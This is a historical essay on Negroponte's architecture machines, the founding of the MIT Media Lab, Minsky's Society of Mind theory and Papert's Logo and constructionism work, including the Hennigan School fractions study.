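# Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and Nicholas Negroponte at the MIT Media Lab

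## Negroponte's machine partners and the founding of the Media Lab

The MIT Media Lab is a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies how people communicate, learn and make things with computers. It opened in 1985. Nicholas Negroponte, an architect who had turned to computing, founded it with Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had long worked together on artificial intelligence (AI), joined them on the founding faculty.

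Negroponte, born in 1943 into a Greek shipping family, grew up between the United States and Europe. He did well in mathematics and in art, and he recalled choosing architecture to combine the two in the InfiniteMIT interview *Nicholas Negroponte ’66, MAR ’66*. As a student at MIT, he became more interested in making tools for other people to design with than in designing buildings. In 1967 he and his colleague Leon Groisser founded the Architecture Machine Group, the largest of the half-dozen groups that later merged into the Media Lab.

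Minsky (1927–2016) was one of the founders of AI. Stewart Brand's *The Media Lab* (1987), based on three months' work at the Lab, describes how Minsky's research at MIT began. Wiesner met him in a hallway in 1959 and asked whether he had enough money. Minsky said he would like a room and a couple of students, and by the next Monday he had the room and money for the students. By the 1980s he was working on the Society of Mind, a theory that intelligence arises from many simple parts, none of them intelligent.

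Papert (1928–2016) was a South African mathematician with two doctorates who had worked in Geneva with the child psychologist Jean Piaget. He came to MIT in 1963 and soon co-directed the AI Lab with Minsky, according to MIT News' *Professor Emeritus Seymour Papert, pioneer of constructionist learning, dies at 88*. Teachers knew him for Logo, a programming language for children, and for constructionism, his view that people learn best while making something.

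### What a machine partner was to do

Computers could already draw for architects in the 1960s, but Steven Coons, a computer graphics pioneer who had supervised Negroponte's thesis, thought they did little more. In an introduction to one chapter of Negroponte's *Soft Architecture Machines* (1975), he complained that most graphics systems offered an "idiot-slave model of a fast draftsman who doesn't eat". Negroponte had finished the book in 1972, but trouble with computerized typesetting delayed it for three years.

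In his first book, *The Architecture Machine* (1970), which Brand quotes at length, Negroponte described the architect and the computer as two associates, neither master nor slave. The machine would observe how a particular architect worked, pick up the architect's turns of phrase and build a model to predict how he or she would behave in conversation. In time the two would work so closely that they would argue and compromise their way to ideas "unrealizable by either conversant alone". This last goal is much the hardest, because an assistant can learn an architect's habits without ever being able to propose a building.

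The machine had to know its user this well because context matters. Negroponte argued that a design rule that works in one place does harm in another, and that a machine unable to recognize the difference will only carry out the prejudices of its programmers. He called such machines "unethical robots". In *Soft Architecture Machines* he gave an everyday example. His eighteen-month-old child understood a question about brushing teeth when Negroponte asked it at half past eight in the morning, standing in a towel after his shower. The child would have had no idea what he meant if he had asked the same question at the front door at half past eight in the evening.

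People leave much unsaid, and a partner has to fill it in. Drawing on work with the cybernetician Gordon Pask, Negroponte proposed that a machine would need three models to do this. The first is its model of the user, such as how this person sketches and what they think about architecture. The machine would use this model to predict what the user meant, and could check the prediction against what the user turned out to have meant, a millisecond or a year later. At first it should keep quiet. Later it would guess, often wrongly, as people do with a new acquaintance.

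The second model is the machine's model of the user's model of it. A person leaves out only what he expects the other party to understand. If the machine correctly guesses that a certain mark means a door in the wall, it can also infer that the user expected it to guess this, and so learn what it can safely assume next time. The third is the machine's model of what the user believes the machine thinks of him. Negroponte admitted that this sounds circuitous, but he thought that in human relations, what a person believes another thinks of him matters as much as what the other really thinks. He described a deep acquaintance as the point where the third model converges with the first.

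He also wanted machine partners to sense the world directly, because a computer that receives only typed descriptions also receives the user's omissions and biases. So the group built cameras, touch devices and a toy tank with very crude vision. Negroponte even concluded that, absurd as it might seem, a machine must have a body like a human's to share in intelligent behavior. He admitted that the group had worked in the "blind faith" that the pieces would somehow fall into place.

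Negroponte's "acid test" of success, he wrote in the preface, was whether he could get on with a machine in the same way as he got on with Groisser. By his account, Groisser gave him unreserved criticism, held his wilder fantasies in check and got the group out of trouble when he was away. A machine that passed would therefore have to tell Negroponte when he was wrong. In the better-known test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine has to pass for a human being with a judge who does not know which it is. The judge in Negroponte's test is Negroponte himself, who built the machine and knows what he is talking to, so nobody could score it fairly. Still, the test shows what he was after, and it is reasonable to judge his own machines by it.

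### From URBAN5 to SEEK

Negroponte's first machine partner, URBAN5 (1967), was a design program meant to hold a dialogue with an architect. According to the blog post *Misfits and architecture machines*, he judged it a failure because it could not adapt to its user and its dialogue was too primitive. His group's next system added ways of sensing and handling things, including a robot arm.

That arm was the working part of SEEK, which the group showed at the Jewish Museum in New York from September 16 to November 8, 1970, in an exhibition called *Software*. Visitors saw a large glass case containing five hundred two-inch metal-plated cubes and a colony of gerbils. The computer held a model of every cube's position, with the cubes in strict rows. The gerbils, which the group had picked for their curiosity, knocked the cubes about. The arm then searched the case for cubes that no longer matched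 the model. When a cube was slightly crooked, the arm straightened it. When a cube was well out of place, the arm straightened it in its new position, on the assumption that the gerbils wanted it there. Over the weeks, the layout drifted toward one that reflected how the animals used the space.

Negroponte said SEEK was meant to show how a machine handles a mismatch between its model of the world and the world itself. It did so in a small way. No person told the computer where the cubes had gone, and when the mismatch was large enough, the computer changed its model to fit the cubes' actual positions. Most programs of the time had no contact with the outside world that could show they were wrong.

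SEEK was a very poor partner. Its only means of inferring what the gerbils wanted was a rule about distance, which could not distinguish an animal that pushed a cube on purpose from one that bumped into it. Negroponte's description does not mention the machine learning the gerbils' habits or checking whether its inferences were right. Studio International's *New York commentary* (1970) made a similar point. Jack Burnham, the exhibition's organizer, had presented SEEK as a way to find out how living creatures adjust to a changing environment, but the review described it as a test of how the computer adjusted to the gerbils. The reviewer still thought the experiment was important.

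SEEK may also have harmed the gerbils. The historian Molly Wright Steenson counted four hundred blocks and wrote that SEEK "tended to kill the gerbils". Nick Axel read her description to Negroponte in a 2019 interview in *Terms and Conditions*, but Negroponte's reply did not mention the gerbils.

Minsky also told the story of SEEK in *Nicholas Negroponte's lab*, an oral history recorded in 2011, but he got some details wrong. He called the gerbils guinea pigs and said the exhibit was Negroponte's PhD thesis. Negroponte's MIT degrees are in architecture and date from 1966, four years before the exhibition. Minsky remembered an arm that put the blocks back, and some question about what the animals intended, but he gave up on explaining the purpose. He omitted the rule that left some blocks where the gerbils had pushed them, without which SEEK would only have tidied up after the animals.

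### Put That There

About ten years later the group built a system that worked much more like a conversation. Put That There (1979 or 1980; Brand gives both dates) ran in what the group called the Media Room, where one whole wall was a computer screen. The user sat in an armchair in the middle with a position sensor on his wrist, and a cross appeared on the wall where he pointed. If the wall showed a map of the Caribbean with ships on it, he could point at a yellow ship and say "Put that", and the ship would light up. A computer voice would ask "Where?" He would swing his arm to another part of the sea and say "there", and the ship would disappear and reappear in the new spot.

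The words in this command mean little without the pointing, since "that" could be any ship and "there" could be anywhere. Pointing alone would indicate a place but not what to do with it. Negroponte liked to explain the principle with the example of a dinner guest in a country whose language he does not speak. When someone asks for the water in Swedish, the guest passes it because he sees the speaker looking at the pitcher and the empty glass. When the talk moves on to local politics, he is lost. A machine that takes in several channels at once can likewise manage with a poor grasp of each, which mattered a good deal in 1980, when computers recognized speech badly. Negroponte expected that to change soon, but decades later he told InfiniteMIT that he had been most wrong about how fast good speech recognition would come.

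The dinner party example also shows the limit of the demonstration, in which everything discussed was visible on the wall, like the water on the table. The machine could ask where to move a ship, but it had no reason to ask why, and it could not object that the ship was better off where it was. In Negroponte's terms, it had perhaps a small part of the first model and none of the other two. InfiniteMIT's *Soft Machine* (1984) put an on-screen character in front of several ordinary programs, so that a user could search a collection of buildings by talking to it. The narrator rightly describes the interface as only "metaphorically, a person".

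To explain why the work stopped short at this point for so long, Brand borrowed Minsky's idea of the tyranny of subgoals, in which people set out for one thing, find that they need another first, and never get past it. Negroponte had wanted to help architects and decided that a helpful machine must first be able to converse. Twenty-three years later he was still working on conversation. He had also left part of the problem to others. In 1970 he thought a machine partner needed intelligence, intimacy with its user and a rich dialogue, and he took on the last two because he thought his friends Minsky and Papert were dealing well with the first. Any ideas of the machine's own would have to come from their work.

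### The founding

As president of MIT, Wiesner had an office about two hundred yards from the Architecture Machine Group, and he liked to bring visitors there because the lab had things to look at. Negroponte told InfiniteMIT that around 1978 or 1979, Wiesner said he planned to return to the faculty after his presidency but there was no lab he wanted to join. Negroponte proposed that they build one. He admits it is a slight exaggeration to say they designed the Media Lab as a place for Wiesner to go.

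Wiesner had older reasons too. In the 1950s he had directed MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, where engineers worked beside linguists, psychologists and biologists, and he had hoped to follow it with a center for the communication sciences. MIT's president promised him $10 million for the center but then spent the money on faculty salaries. Brand suspected that the Media Lab was a second try at that center, though Wiesner denied it.

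To raise money, Negroponte showed a slide of three overlapping circles, labeled broadcasting, publishing and computers, and argued that the three industries were about to merge. Other building projects were already waiting to ask MIT's usual donors, so the two men went to film studios, publishers and Japanese electronics companies instead. Koji Kobayashi, the chairman of NEC, agreed the fastest. He sent them out of the room while he spoke to his board, and ten minutes later he offered a million dollars, half for the building and half toward a faculty chair.

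During this period, Negroponte and Papert also worked in Paris at the World Center for Personal Computation and Human Development. The French publisher Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber had persuaded President Mitterrand's government to set it up to bring computers to poorer countries. Negroponte was its first executive director and Papert its chief scientist. Papert ran projects in French cities and in Senegal, where a photograph on MIT News shows him with a student in 1982. Fourteen months after Negroponte started, both men were back at MIT, worn out by political infighting and disgusted that the center had become commercial and narrowly French. Brand writes that the fund-raising for the Lab was over before Negroponte left, but Negroponte remembers traveling for it with Wiesner until about 1983, so it probably was not quite over.

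The Lab opened in 1985 in a new building designed by I. M. Pei. Its sponsored research came to $3.7 million in 1985–86 and $6 million the year after, most of it from about a hundred sponsors, nearly all of them companies. A company that paid $300,000 a year could look at all $6 million worth of work, and so could its competitors. MIT also let the Lab admit students, hire faculty and award degrees, which none of its other laboratories could do.

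Many sponsors walked through the Lab, so researchers needed something to show them, and the Lab's motto was "demo or die". Brand explains that researchers had to make the case for an idea by showing it working at least once, without faking it. Negroponte traces the habit to architecture school, where students build a model and then defend it to their teachers. He did not coin the phrase, and told Axel in *Terms and Conditions* that he first saw it on a clock in the designer Muriel Cooper's workshop, with the letters in place of the numbers, and that she may have coined it. Put That There was ideal for this kind of demonstration, but the acid test was much harder to demonstrate because a visitor cannot see in five minutes whether a machine has come to know someone over years.

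On InfiniteMIT, Negroponte describes the first faculty as "refugees". He said that electrical engineering did not really appreciate Minsky, mathematics did not appreciate Papert, and the humanities did not understand Barry Vercoe, who made music with computers. The word is an exaggeration, since Minsky had started one of the most important AI laboratories in the world and Papert had held a named chair in education at MIT from 1974 to 1981. Both were well established, though no single department covered either man's interests.

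Minsky gives a more practical account in *The beginning of the Media Lab at MIT*. Papert wanted to try his ideas with children, and a building for children needs things that an AI laboratory lacks, such as more fire exits. That research therefore moved out of the AI Lab, and when Negroponte expanded his group, he recruited both Minsky and Papert. The account is plausible but contains two slips. Minsky says that he and Papert had already run "the Media Lab" for some years, but he must mean the AI Lab, which they had stopped running by 1972. He also dates the growth of Negroponte's group to the 1950s, when Negroponte was still a schoolboy.

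Negroponte wanted Minsky and Papert to give the Lab depth. He said a laboratory devoted to sound and light risked being "all icing and no cake", and some visitors thought it was. His answer to them was Papert's thinking about how children learn and Minsky's about intelligence and common sense. He believed the two men also drew other serious thinkers to the Lab. Sponsors did not value their work equally. In early 1987, by Brand's count, Papert's school project had about $1 million a year, while Minsky worked in a loose group with $300,000 that Brand called the Lab's lunatic fringe. The group that carried on directly from the Media Room had $200,000.

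## Minsky's Society of Mind and the research it shaped

When Negroponte left the problem of intelligence to Minsky and Papert, they were trying to get a computer to play with children's building blocks. In the late 1960s, they and their students at MIT's AI Lab connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer so that it could look at a structure and build a copy. This took several years and hundreds of small programs. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) recalled that many everyday problems were more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard. For instance, someone had to program the robot not to take its next block from the bottom of the tower it was building, which any child knows not to do.

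No single method worked well. The camera alone rarely revealed a block's shape, so the programs also had to use knowledge of which shapes were likely, and they checked the result with touch sensors in the hand's fingertips.

### Toy blocks and good descriptions

Minsky and Papert explained the thinking behind this work in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), which MIT issued in 1972 as *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*. They argued that a machine first needs good descriptions of things, and that the problem of learning would "vanish" once researchers knew how to construct them. They used "description" to mean a structure that represents some features of a thing and the relations between them, and leaves out the rest.

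Their best example was a program by Patrick Winston that learned what an arch is. Winston showed it two upright blocks with a third lying across them and told it that this was an arch. The program stored a network of relations, such as which block supported which. The next scene was the same except that the uprights touched. Winston said it was not an arch, so the program added a rule that the uprights must not touch. In the third scene the uprights did not support the top block. Winston said this was not an arch either, and the program added a rule that they must support it. The last scene had a wedge on top instead of a brick, and Winston said that it was an arch. The program searched its stored classes for the smallest one that included both bricks and wedges, and found "prism". It now defined an arch as a prism supported by two upright blocks that do not touch.

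Four examples were enough because Winston had built so much knowledge into the program, including the ideas of contact, support and a prism. Minsky and Papert admitted that examples in the wrong order could put the program hopelessly off track. They did not consider this built-in knowledge cheating, because they thought a child who learns something from one explanation also has a lot of knowledge to fit it into.

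Minsky and Papert were much less impressed by machines that learn by adjusting numerical weights. Such a machine learns a list of numbers, none of which means anything without the others, so they thought the rest of the system could not build on what it had learned. They also suspected, but could not prove, that no procedure could train a network of several layers through small local corrections. They were wrong on both points, since today's leading AI systems are networks of many layers, trained by small corrections to their weights, and can build on what they have learned. Their complaint that the separate numbers mean little has held up better.

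Minsky and Papert defended the toy blocks as a "micro-world", a model so simplified that almost every statement in it would be false of the real world. They pointed out that engineers use such models all the time. An engineer may assume at first that a machine has no friction and get the absurd answer that it offers infinite resistance to being shaken at a certain frequency. The engineer takes this as a sign that something interesting happens near that frequency, and switches to a slightly more realistic model to study it. An intelligent machine would need many micro-worlds and would have to know when to switch between them.

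The *Progress Report* defers the job of joining micro-worlds together. In their *Proposal to Arpa for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert planned to move from blocks to electronic parts, with their curves, colors and shadows. They also wanted the language programs to build a model of the person giving the instructions, which is close to the first of Negroponte's three models.

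### Builder and the agents beneath it

The Society of Mind was an attempt to explain how many different kinds of knowledge could work together in one mind. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to discussions between Minsky and Papert in the early 1970s. Push Singh, a student of Minsky's at the Media Lab, talked to both men about its history. Minsky and Papert had a substantial draft of a book by 1976, but they abandoned it because the ideas were not mature enough. Papert turned to education, and Minsky continued alone. The book he published in 1986 consists of short essays, most of them a page long.

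Minsky's main example is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder is in charge, but it only switches on three other agents: Begin, which chooses a place for the tower; Add, which adds a block; and End, which decides whether the tower is high enough. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, which rely on simpler agents such as See, Grasp and Move. The agents at the bottom work the muscles.

From outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky therefore calls Builder an agent when he means the switch alone, and an agency when he means everything that Builder and its helpers accomplish together. He insisted that no agent may itself be intelligent, because the theory would then explain nothing. It would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside it. Whenever an agent seems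 to need intelligence, the theorist has to replace it with a group of simpler ones.

A strict chain of command is not enough when two agents need each other's help. If one block may be hiding another, See needs Move to push the front block aside, but Move needs See to check that nothing is in the arm's way. Minsky solved this by giving agents a temporary memory, so that See can interrupt one job to do another and then pick up where it stopped.

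Agents can also conflict. The child likes knocking towers down as well as building them, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Builder and Wrecker are both subordinate to an agent called Play-with-Blocks, which grows weaker if they cannot agree on whether the tower is high enough. Play-with-Dolls may then take over. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play itself, and Eat or Sleep can take control. Minsky calls this the principle of noncompromise: the longer an agent's subordinates conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its rivals. He uses it to explain why small distractions are easy to ignore when work is going well and almost impossible to ignore when it is going badly. It also explains why the child kicks the tower over on the way to bed. Once Play has lost control, nothing restrains Wrecker, which needs only a moment to knock the tower down.

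In Minsky's theory, some agents control others by trickery. He describes getting sleepy while working on a problem and staying awake by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. In his terms, the agent Work could not switch off Sleep directly, so it used Anger to do so. He thought this indirect control was a safeguard, because a creature that could simply switch off sleep or hunger would soon die.

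Minsky proposed that memory works through K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines". When someone solves a problem, a K-line attaches to the agents active at that moment. Switching it on later arouses the same agents and partly restores the mind's earlier state. Kenneth Haase, an MIT student, compared this to repairing a bicycle with red paint smeared on your hands. Every tool you use ends up with red marks, so next time you can take out all the red tools before you begin.

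Haase's method would also mark a wrench that did not fit, and Minsky admitted that K-lines would need cleverer rules. One of his rules was that a K-line should attach firmly to agents at a middle level of detail and only weakly to those above and below. An adult who once built toy towers can then reuse Find, Get and Put when building a house, without the old goal of making a tower or the skill of picking up a small block, which are no use there. A K-line should not restore a past moment completely, because the person would then forget why he had wanted to remember it.

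### Papert's Principle and the water jars

Papert's main contribution to the theory concerns an experiment by Piaget. An experimenter shows a child two short, wide jars that hold the same amount of water and pours the water from one into a tall, thin jar. A typical five-year-old says the tall jar has more, but a typical seven-year-old says the amounts are the same because it is the same water.

Minsky explains this with three agents. Tall reports "more" because the water is higher, Thin reports "less" because the column is narrower, and Confined reports "the same" because nobody added or removed any water. The younger child has all three but ranks them in a fixed order with Tall first, so the child answers "more". The older child has no new way of judging water but has acquired two managers. One, Appearance, is in charge of Tall and Thin and gives no answer when they disagree. The other,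 History, then takes over and goes by Confined, so the older child correctly answers "the same".

Minsky named the general idea Papert's Principle. It holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing what one already knows, and not only from new skills. Minsky and Papert had fairly good evidence against the rival explanation, that young children lack the necessary logic or cannot see past appearances. When the experimenter pours the water behind a screen and says what is happening, a younger child may say that the amounts are the same, then change the answer after seeing the jars. A child who lacked the logic altogether should not give the right answer even with the screen.

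The principle may also explain why lessons in conservation work badly. Minsky writes that children can learn to give the correct answers but often do not apply them outside the lesson. He thought that without the managers, they have to memorize each case as a separate rule. His five-year-old daughter knew there was something she had not yet learned. When a visiting psychologist tried the jars on her, she said one looked as if it had more, but that he should ask her brother, because "He has conservation already."

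The two managers are harder to defend. Minsky says that everything depends on grouping the right agents, and that putting Tall with Confined would only make things worse. He thinks a child groups them correctly because Tall and Thin are more alike and probably lie close together in the brain. He had no neurological evidence for this, and the experiment cannot provide any. The experiment supports the idea that young children have knowledge they fail to use, but a different arrangement of managers could produce the same answers.

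### What the theory did at the Lab

The working system that most clearly shows Minsky's influence is by Pattie Maes, who later joined the Lab's faculty. In 1989 she published a method for a robot or program to choose its next action without a central planner. Each simple behavior lists the conditions it needs to run and the effects it has. It gains strength when it fits the present situation or serves a current goal. It also passes strength to behaviors that would make it possible, and takes strength from those that would undo its conditions. A behavior runs when its conditions hold and it is strong enough. According to Singh, the Society of Mind directly inspired this work. Maes kept Minsky's idea of competition between simple parts but did not use his managers.

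Singh's own project, Open Mind Common Sense, came from Minsky's belief that common sense consists of a vast number of small practical ideas. Starting around 2000, it asked volunteers on the web to type in everyday facts that people seldom bother to state. Singh also worked closely with Minsky and wrote with him about how to combine many ways of thinking in one system. He criticized Cyc, an older and larger database of common sense, for containing a great deal about the outside world and far less about how to learn, reason and reflect. The same criticism applies to his own project, because a collection of facts gives the agents something to work with but does not organize those agents.

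The connection with the Vivarium is looser. Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Apple, ran this project on simulated animals, and Brand worked on it during his time at the Lab. Brand also saw seven-foot helium blimps cruising the building's atrium, which computers were training to behave like fish that feed, form schools and look for a comfortable temperature. An artificial fish that has to choose between food and warmth has the same problem as Minsky's child, torn between Eat, Sleep and Play, but anyone who builds an artificial animal will run into that problem, with or without Minsky's book. Minsky thanked Kay for supporting many of his students with money from Xerox, Atari and Apple in turn, which shows that the two were close but not that Minsky's theory shaped the animals.

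In music, the composer Tod Machover based his *Brain Opera* (1996) on Minsky's book and had the audience help to make the music. The book's influence on the opera is certain, but an opera cannot show whether minds work as Minsky described. The Lab was also still teaching the theory in 2015, when its course slides, *Society of Mind*, used the world of blocks and the quarrel between Work and Sleep.

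Outside the Lab, Minsky's student Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with many small processors working at once. Minsky wrote that its purpose was to embody societies of mind. Other systems resemble Minsky's theory by coincidence. Cyc divides its knowledge into regions that closely resemble Minsky's agencies, but Singh traces them to an idea of John McCarthy's. Soar, a general model of thinking developed by Allen Newell and others, stores the results of solved problems in a way that resembles K-lines, as Minsky noticed. But Newell wanted to explain the mind with as few mechanisms as possible, which is the opposite of what Minsky wanted.

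### Is it a theory at all?

The main objection to the Society of Mind is that it is a collection of suggestions, too loose to build or test. Singh, who admired the book and reread it every year, provides much of the evidence for this objection. He says that few people have tried to build much of the theory, partly because Minsky scattered its working parts through the book. Researchers built Soar several times, but by 2003 nobody had built a literal version of K-lines. Minsky also made the book hard to check by removing words like "possibly" and every reference to scientific evidence. He explains in the postscript that most of his statements were speculation and that it would have been tedious to keep saying so.

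In the same postscript, Minsky answers the objection in advance. He admits to making hundreds of assumptions, but argues that evolution has filled the brain with many different mechanisms and any simple theory would miss most of them. Physicists can manage with a few simple laws, he says, because the universe happens to allow it. He thought it was too early to weed out unproved ideas when psychology had no framework to fit them into. He and Papert had made a similar point in 1971, when they said that the time for Occam's razor is when one has several good theories, "not before one has any!" Minsky therefore asked readers to treat each of his ideas as a tool for making theories, not as a firm hypothesis.

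This is a fair defense of guessing, but it leaves no way to show that the theory is wrong. Minsky and Papert had set a stricter standard in their *Progress Report*, where they wrote that anyone with a serious theory of vision should be able to use it to make a machine that sees. The Society of Mind has not passed such a test. The block-building robot does not count, since it came first and suggested the theory. Some of the theory's individual ideas have done better. Singh says that K-lines led directly to derivational analogy, in which a program reuses the whole record of how it solved an earlier problem, including the dead ends. Programmers can build such a program and test whether the method helps.

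Singh thought the theory was ahead of its time, because AI had split into dozens of specialties and few researchers worked on the whole mind. Aleatoric Research's *Society of Mind*, a more recent attempt to build on the theory, argues that the problem was the software, which for four decades had no convincing way to coordinate the agents.

In a 2004 panel discussion, published as *The Challenges of IDC* (Kestenbaum, Papert and colleagues, 2005), Minsky blamed the field for its slow progress. He said that researchers would have finished by about 1980 if they had followed the plan in a 1961 paper of his, but that they kept looking for a magic bullet instead. He added, "The idea of finding a central theory is inappropriate." He had argued in *Logical vs. Analogical* that a versatile machine needs several ways of representing knowledge and something to manage them.

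As advice to engineers, this has turned out badly. The systems that can now talk about almost anything rely mainly on one kind of network and a few general training methods, and nobody wrote agents like Builder or Find for them by hand. It is harder to say whether Minsky was wrong about the finished mind, because a network trained in a uniform way may still develop specialized parts. In an appendix to the book, he suspected that distributed learning systems make up most of the human brain. But he did not believe that a brain could work as a single network with every function spread evenly through it.

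## Papert's constructionism and the test of it in schools

Minsky wrote programs to find out how a mind works, and Papert thought children could do the same. In *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert recalled watching psychologists in Geneva use ideas from early computing to think about thinking in new ways. He took up computers largely because he expected children to benefit even more than the psychologists had. He had been working on Logo for years by the time he left the Society of Mind theory to Minsky.

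Papert, Wallace Feurzeig, Cynthia Solomon and others developed the Logo programming language at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In one of the first trials, a seventh-grade class in nearby Lexington spent a year on Logo instead of math, typing on teletypes connected to a distant computer. Papert used to pass an art room on his way to the class, where students were carving soap. They worked on one piece for weeks, changed their minds, looked at each other's carvings and made things their families wanted to keep. He wanted math class to be like that, and for a long time his only name for the idea was "soap-sculpture math".

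### What constructionism adds to Piaget

Piaget called his theory of knowledge constructivism because he held that children build their knowledge out of experience and do not simply receive it. Papert based constructionism, a theory of education, on Piaget's theory, as Falbel explains in *What is constructionism, and what does it have to do with Piaget?* In *Situating Constructionism* (1991), Papert and his student Idit Harel agree with Piaget that learners build their knowledge, and add that they do so especially well when they are deliberately making something other people can see, "whether it's a sand castle on the beach or a theory of the universe".

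Piaget mostly studied what children can do at each stage of development. Ackermann (2021) notes in *Piaget’s Constructivism, Papert’s Constructionism* that he thought children have good reasons for holding on to their views of the world. Papert was more interested in the materials children have to build with. When psychologists ask children to make every possible pair from beads of several colors, most cannot do it systematically until fifth or sixth grade. Piaget would attribute this to the difficulty of the logic. Papert blamed the culture, which gives children plenty of practice with pairs, such as shoes and socks, but very little with systematic procedures. The task is simple for a programmer, who would keep the first color fixed, run through all the second colors, then change the first color and start again. Papert predicted that children who grew up with computers would find this as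 easy as matching knives and forks at the dinner table. He had no data on such children in 1980, since there were hardly any.

Papert also thought Piaget had neglected feeling. He had loved gears before he was two, and at school he understood equations by picturing them as gears. But he did not propose giving every child a set of gears, because another child might not fall in love with them. A computer can take many forms, so he hoped each child would find something in it to love.

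Papert and Harel separate a weak claim, that constructionism suits some people better than ordinary teaching, from a strong claim, that it is better for everyone. They thought it was still too early for researchers to test either claim. By then Logo had been in schools for more than twenty years, and Papert had made a testable prediction in *Mindstorms* that children with computers would learn most of what schools teach "painlessly, successfully, and without organized instruction".

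### The turtle and its bugs

The best-known part of Logo is the turtle, which began as a small wheeled robot with a pen and later became a triangle on a screen. It has a position and a heading. FORWARD 100 moves it a hundred steps in the direction it is facing, and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees on the spot.

Papert printed the commands from one child's early attempt at a square, in which the child found the angle by trying numbers and looking at the result. The child typed FORWARD 100 for the first side, then RIGHT 100, then FORWARD 100 again. The corner looked wrong, so the child erased the second line. Turning another 10 degrees to the right made it worse. The child undid that with LEFT 10, and a second LEFT 10 brought the turn to 90 degrees. The next line came out properly. At the following corner the child typed RIGHT 100 again but immediately corrected it with LEFT 10.

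A child who can draw a square can teach the turtle a new word, SQUARE, and use it in larger programs. A girl called Pamela taught it SQUARE and TRIANGLE, then tried to draw a house by running one after the other. The triangle landed inside the square. Pamela walked along the turtle's path herself and noticed that the triangle began with a right turn, which took it inward. She wrote a triangle that turned left. This put the roof outside the walls, but the house lay on its side. Adding RIGHT 90 at the start of the program stood it upright.

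Papert thought debugging was the most important thing a child could learn from programming. He thought many children are held back because they believe they have either "got it" or "got it wrong", and that in math class they try to forget a wrong answer as fast as possible. Programs almost never work the first time, so the useful question is whether they can be fixed. Papert wanted children to ask the same question about everything they know.

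This is why Papert wanted the child to program the computer. Most schools that had computers used them to drill pupils in arithmetic or spelling, which Papert described as the computer programming the child. A drill program marks an answer wrong and moves on, but the turtle carries out the mistake exactly as the child typed it, so the child can study it. A machine partner of Negroponte's kind might have inferred that Pamela wanted a house and drawn one.

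### The Hennigan School

From 1985, Papert's group at the Media Lab tested these ideas at the Hennigan School, a public elementary school in Boston where most pupils were Black or Hispanic. About a third of the school took part in the experiment, called Project Headlight. Papert told Brand that Boston had one computer for every eighteen students, the best ratio of any large American city, and that this gave each child about an hour a week. Hennigan had about a hundred computers for 220 pupils, who could use them for an hour or two a day.

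The computers stood in large circles in two open areas surrounded by classrooms, so visitors saw children programming and wandering over to look at each other's screens. According to Papert, girls used the computers as much as boys did. Music had been the most hated subject, hated even more than punishment, but now almost all the fourth and fifth graders could read notation and were writing their own pieces. When Papert invited 46 fifth graders to see a new version of Logo on a Saturday morning, all but three came.

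The children also used LEGO/Logo, building machines out of LEGO bricks, gears and motors, connecting them to a computer and writing Logo programs to control them. Before they had motors, one group raced LEGO cars down a track. They discovered friction when an axle that ran through too many holes slowed a car down, and averaging when the same car went a different distance each time. A simple pair of big wheels won every race, and the children argued about whether it was a car. Once they had motors and gears, they learned that a machine has to give up speed to gain power. Papert said the girls accepted this more easily than the boys did. Another group built a snake and needed some physics to hold it together and some mathematics to make it move.

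Most of this comes from Papert, who ran the project and had reason to judge it favorably. The children were clearly enthusiastic, and he thought six months was long enough for the novelty to have worn off. But he also told Brand it was too soon to know what real difference the computers would make.

### Harel's study of fractions

Harel produced the best evidence from Hennigan. For her doctorate she had a fourth-grade class write software to teach fractions to younger children. Harel and Papert (1990) describe the experiment in *Software Design as a Learning Environment*. Seventeen pupils worked on their software for about four hours a week over fifteen weeks, close to seventy hours in all. They could explain fractions in any way they liked, but they had to write down their plans before each session and their problems after it. Once a month, third graders came to try the programs.

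Harel compared them with two other fourth-grade classes in the same school. One, with eighteen pupils, also programmed in Logo every day, and the other, with sixteen, did so once a week in a computer lab. The regular teachers taught all three classes the same two-month unit on fractions.

| Class | Fractions test before | Fractions test after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed software (17 pupils) | 52% | 74% | 22 points |
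| Daily Logo (18 pupils) | 54% | 66% | 12 points |
| Weekly Logo (16 pupils) | 47% | 56% | 9 points |

The designers did especially well on hard questions. On a question that earlier researchers had thought too complex for fourth graders, 66 percent of the designers were right, compared with 29 percent of the other two classes and 33 percent of an earlier sample of sixth to eighth graders. The designers were also better at debugging. When Harel gave all the pupils a faulty program, sixteen of the seventeen designers found every bug, compared with nine of the eighteen pupils in the daily Logo class and two of the sixteen in the weekly one.

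Debbie, one of the designers, is an example of what may have changed. At the start she thought a fraction was the shaded right half of a circle, and when Harel asked about the unshaded half, she said, "It's nothing." She disliked the project and avoided fractions for as long as she could. After about a month she decided that fractions are everywhere, and she spent days programming a house, a sun and two wagons, all divided into halves, to convince other children of this.

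The cause of the class's improvement is much harder to establish. The designers spent dozens of extra hours thinking about fractions, which would help most classes get better at them. They also had a researcher in the room, visitors and video cameras. Harel compared whole classes, so a good teacher or a lucky mix of children could account for part of the difference. She and Papert admit that they could not separate these causes, and say that no single experiment could.

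On the fractions questions in the city's own math test, the designers made about half as many mistakes as the daily Logo class (1.6 per child against 3.2). On the other questions they made slightly more (3.5 against 3.1), but the difference was not significant. Designing software about fractions therefore seems to have taught them a lot about fractions and nothing measurable about the rest of math. Both classes did better than the weekly Logo class on those other questions, which Harel and Papert took as a hint that daily programming helps with math in general. This evidence is weak because the weekly class had started out behind.

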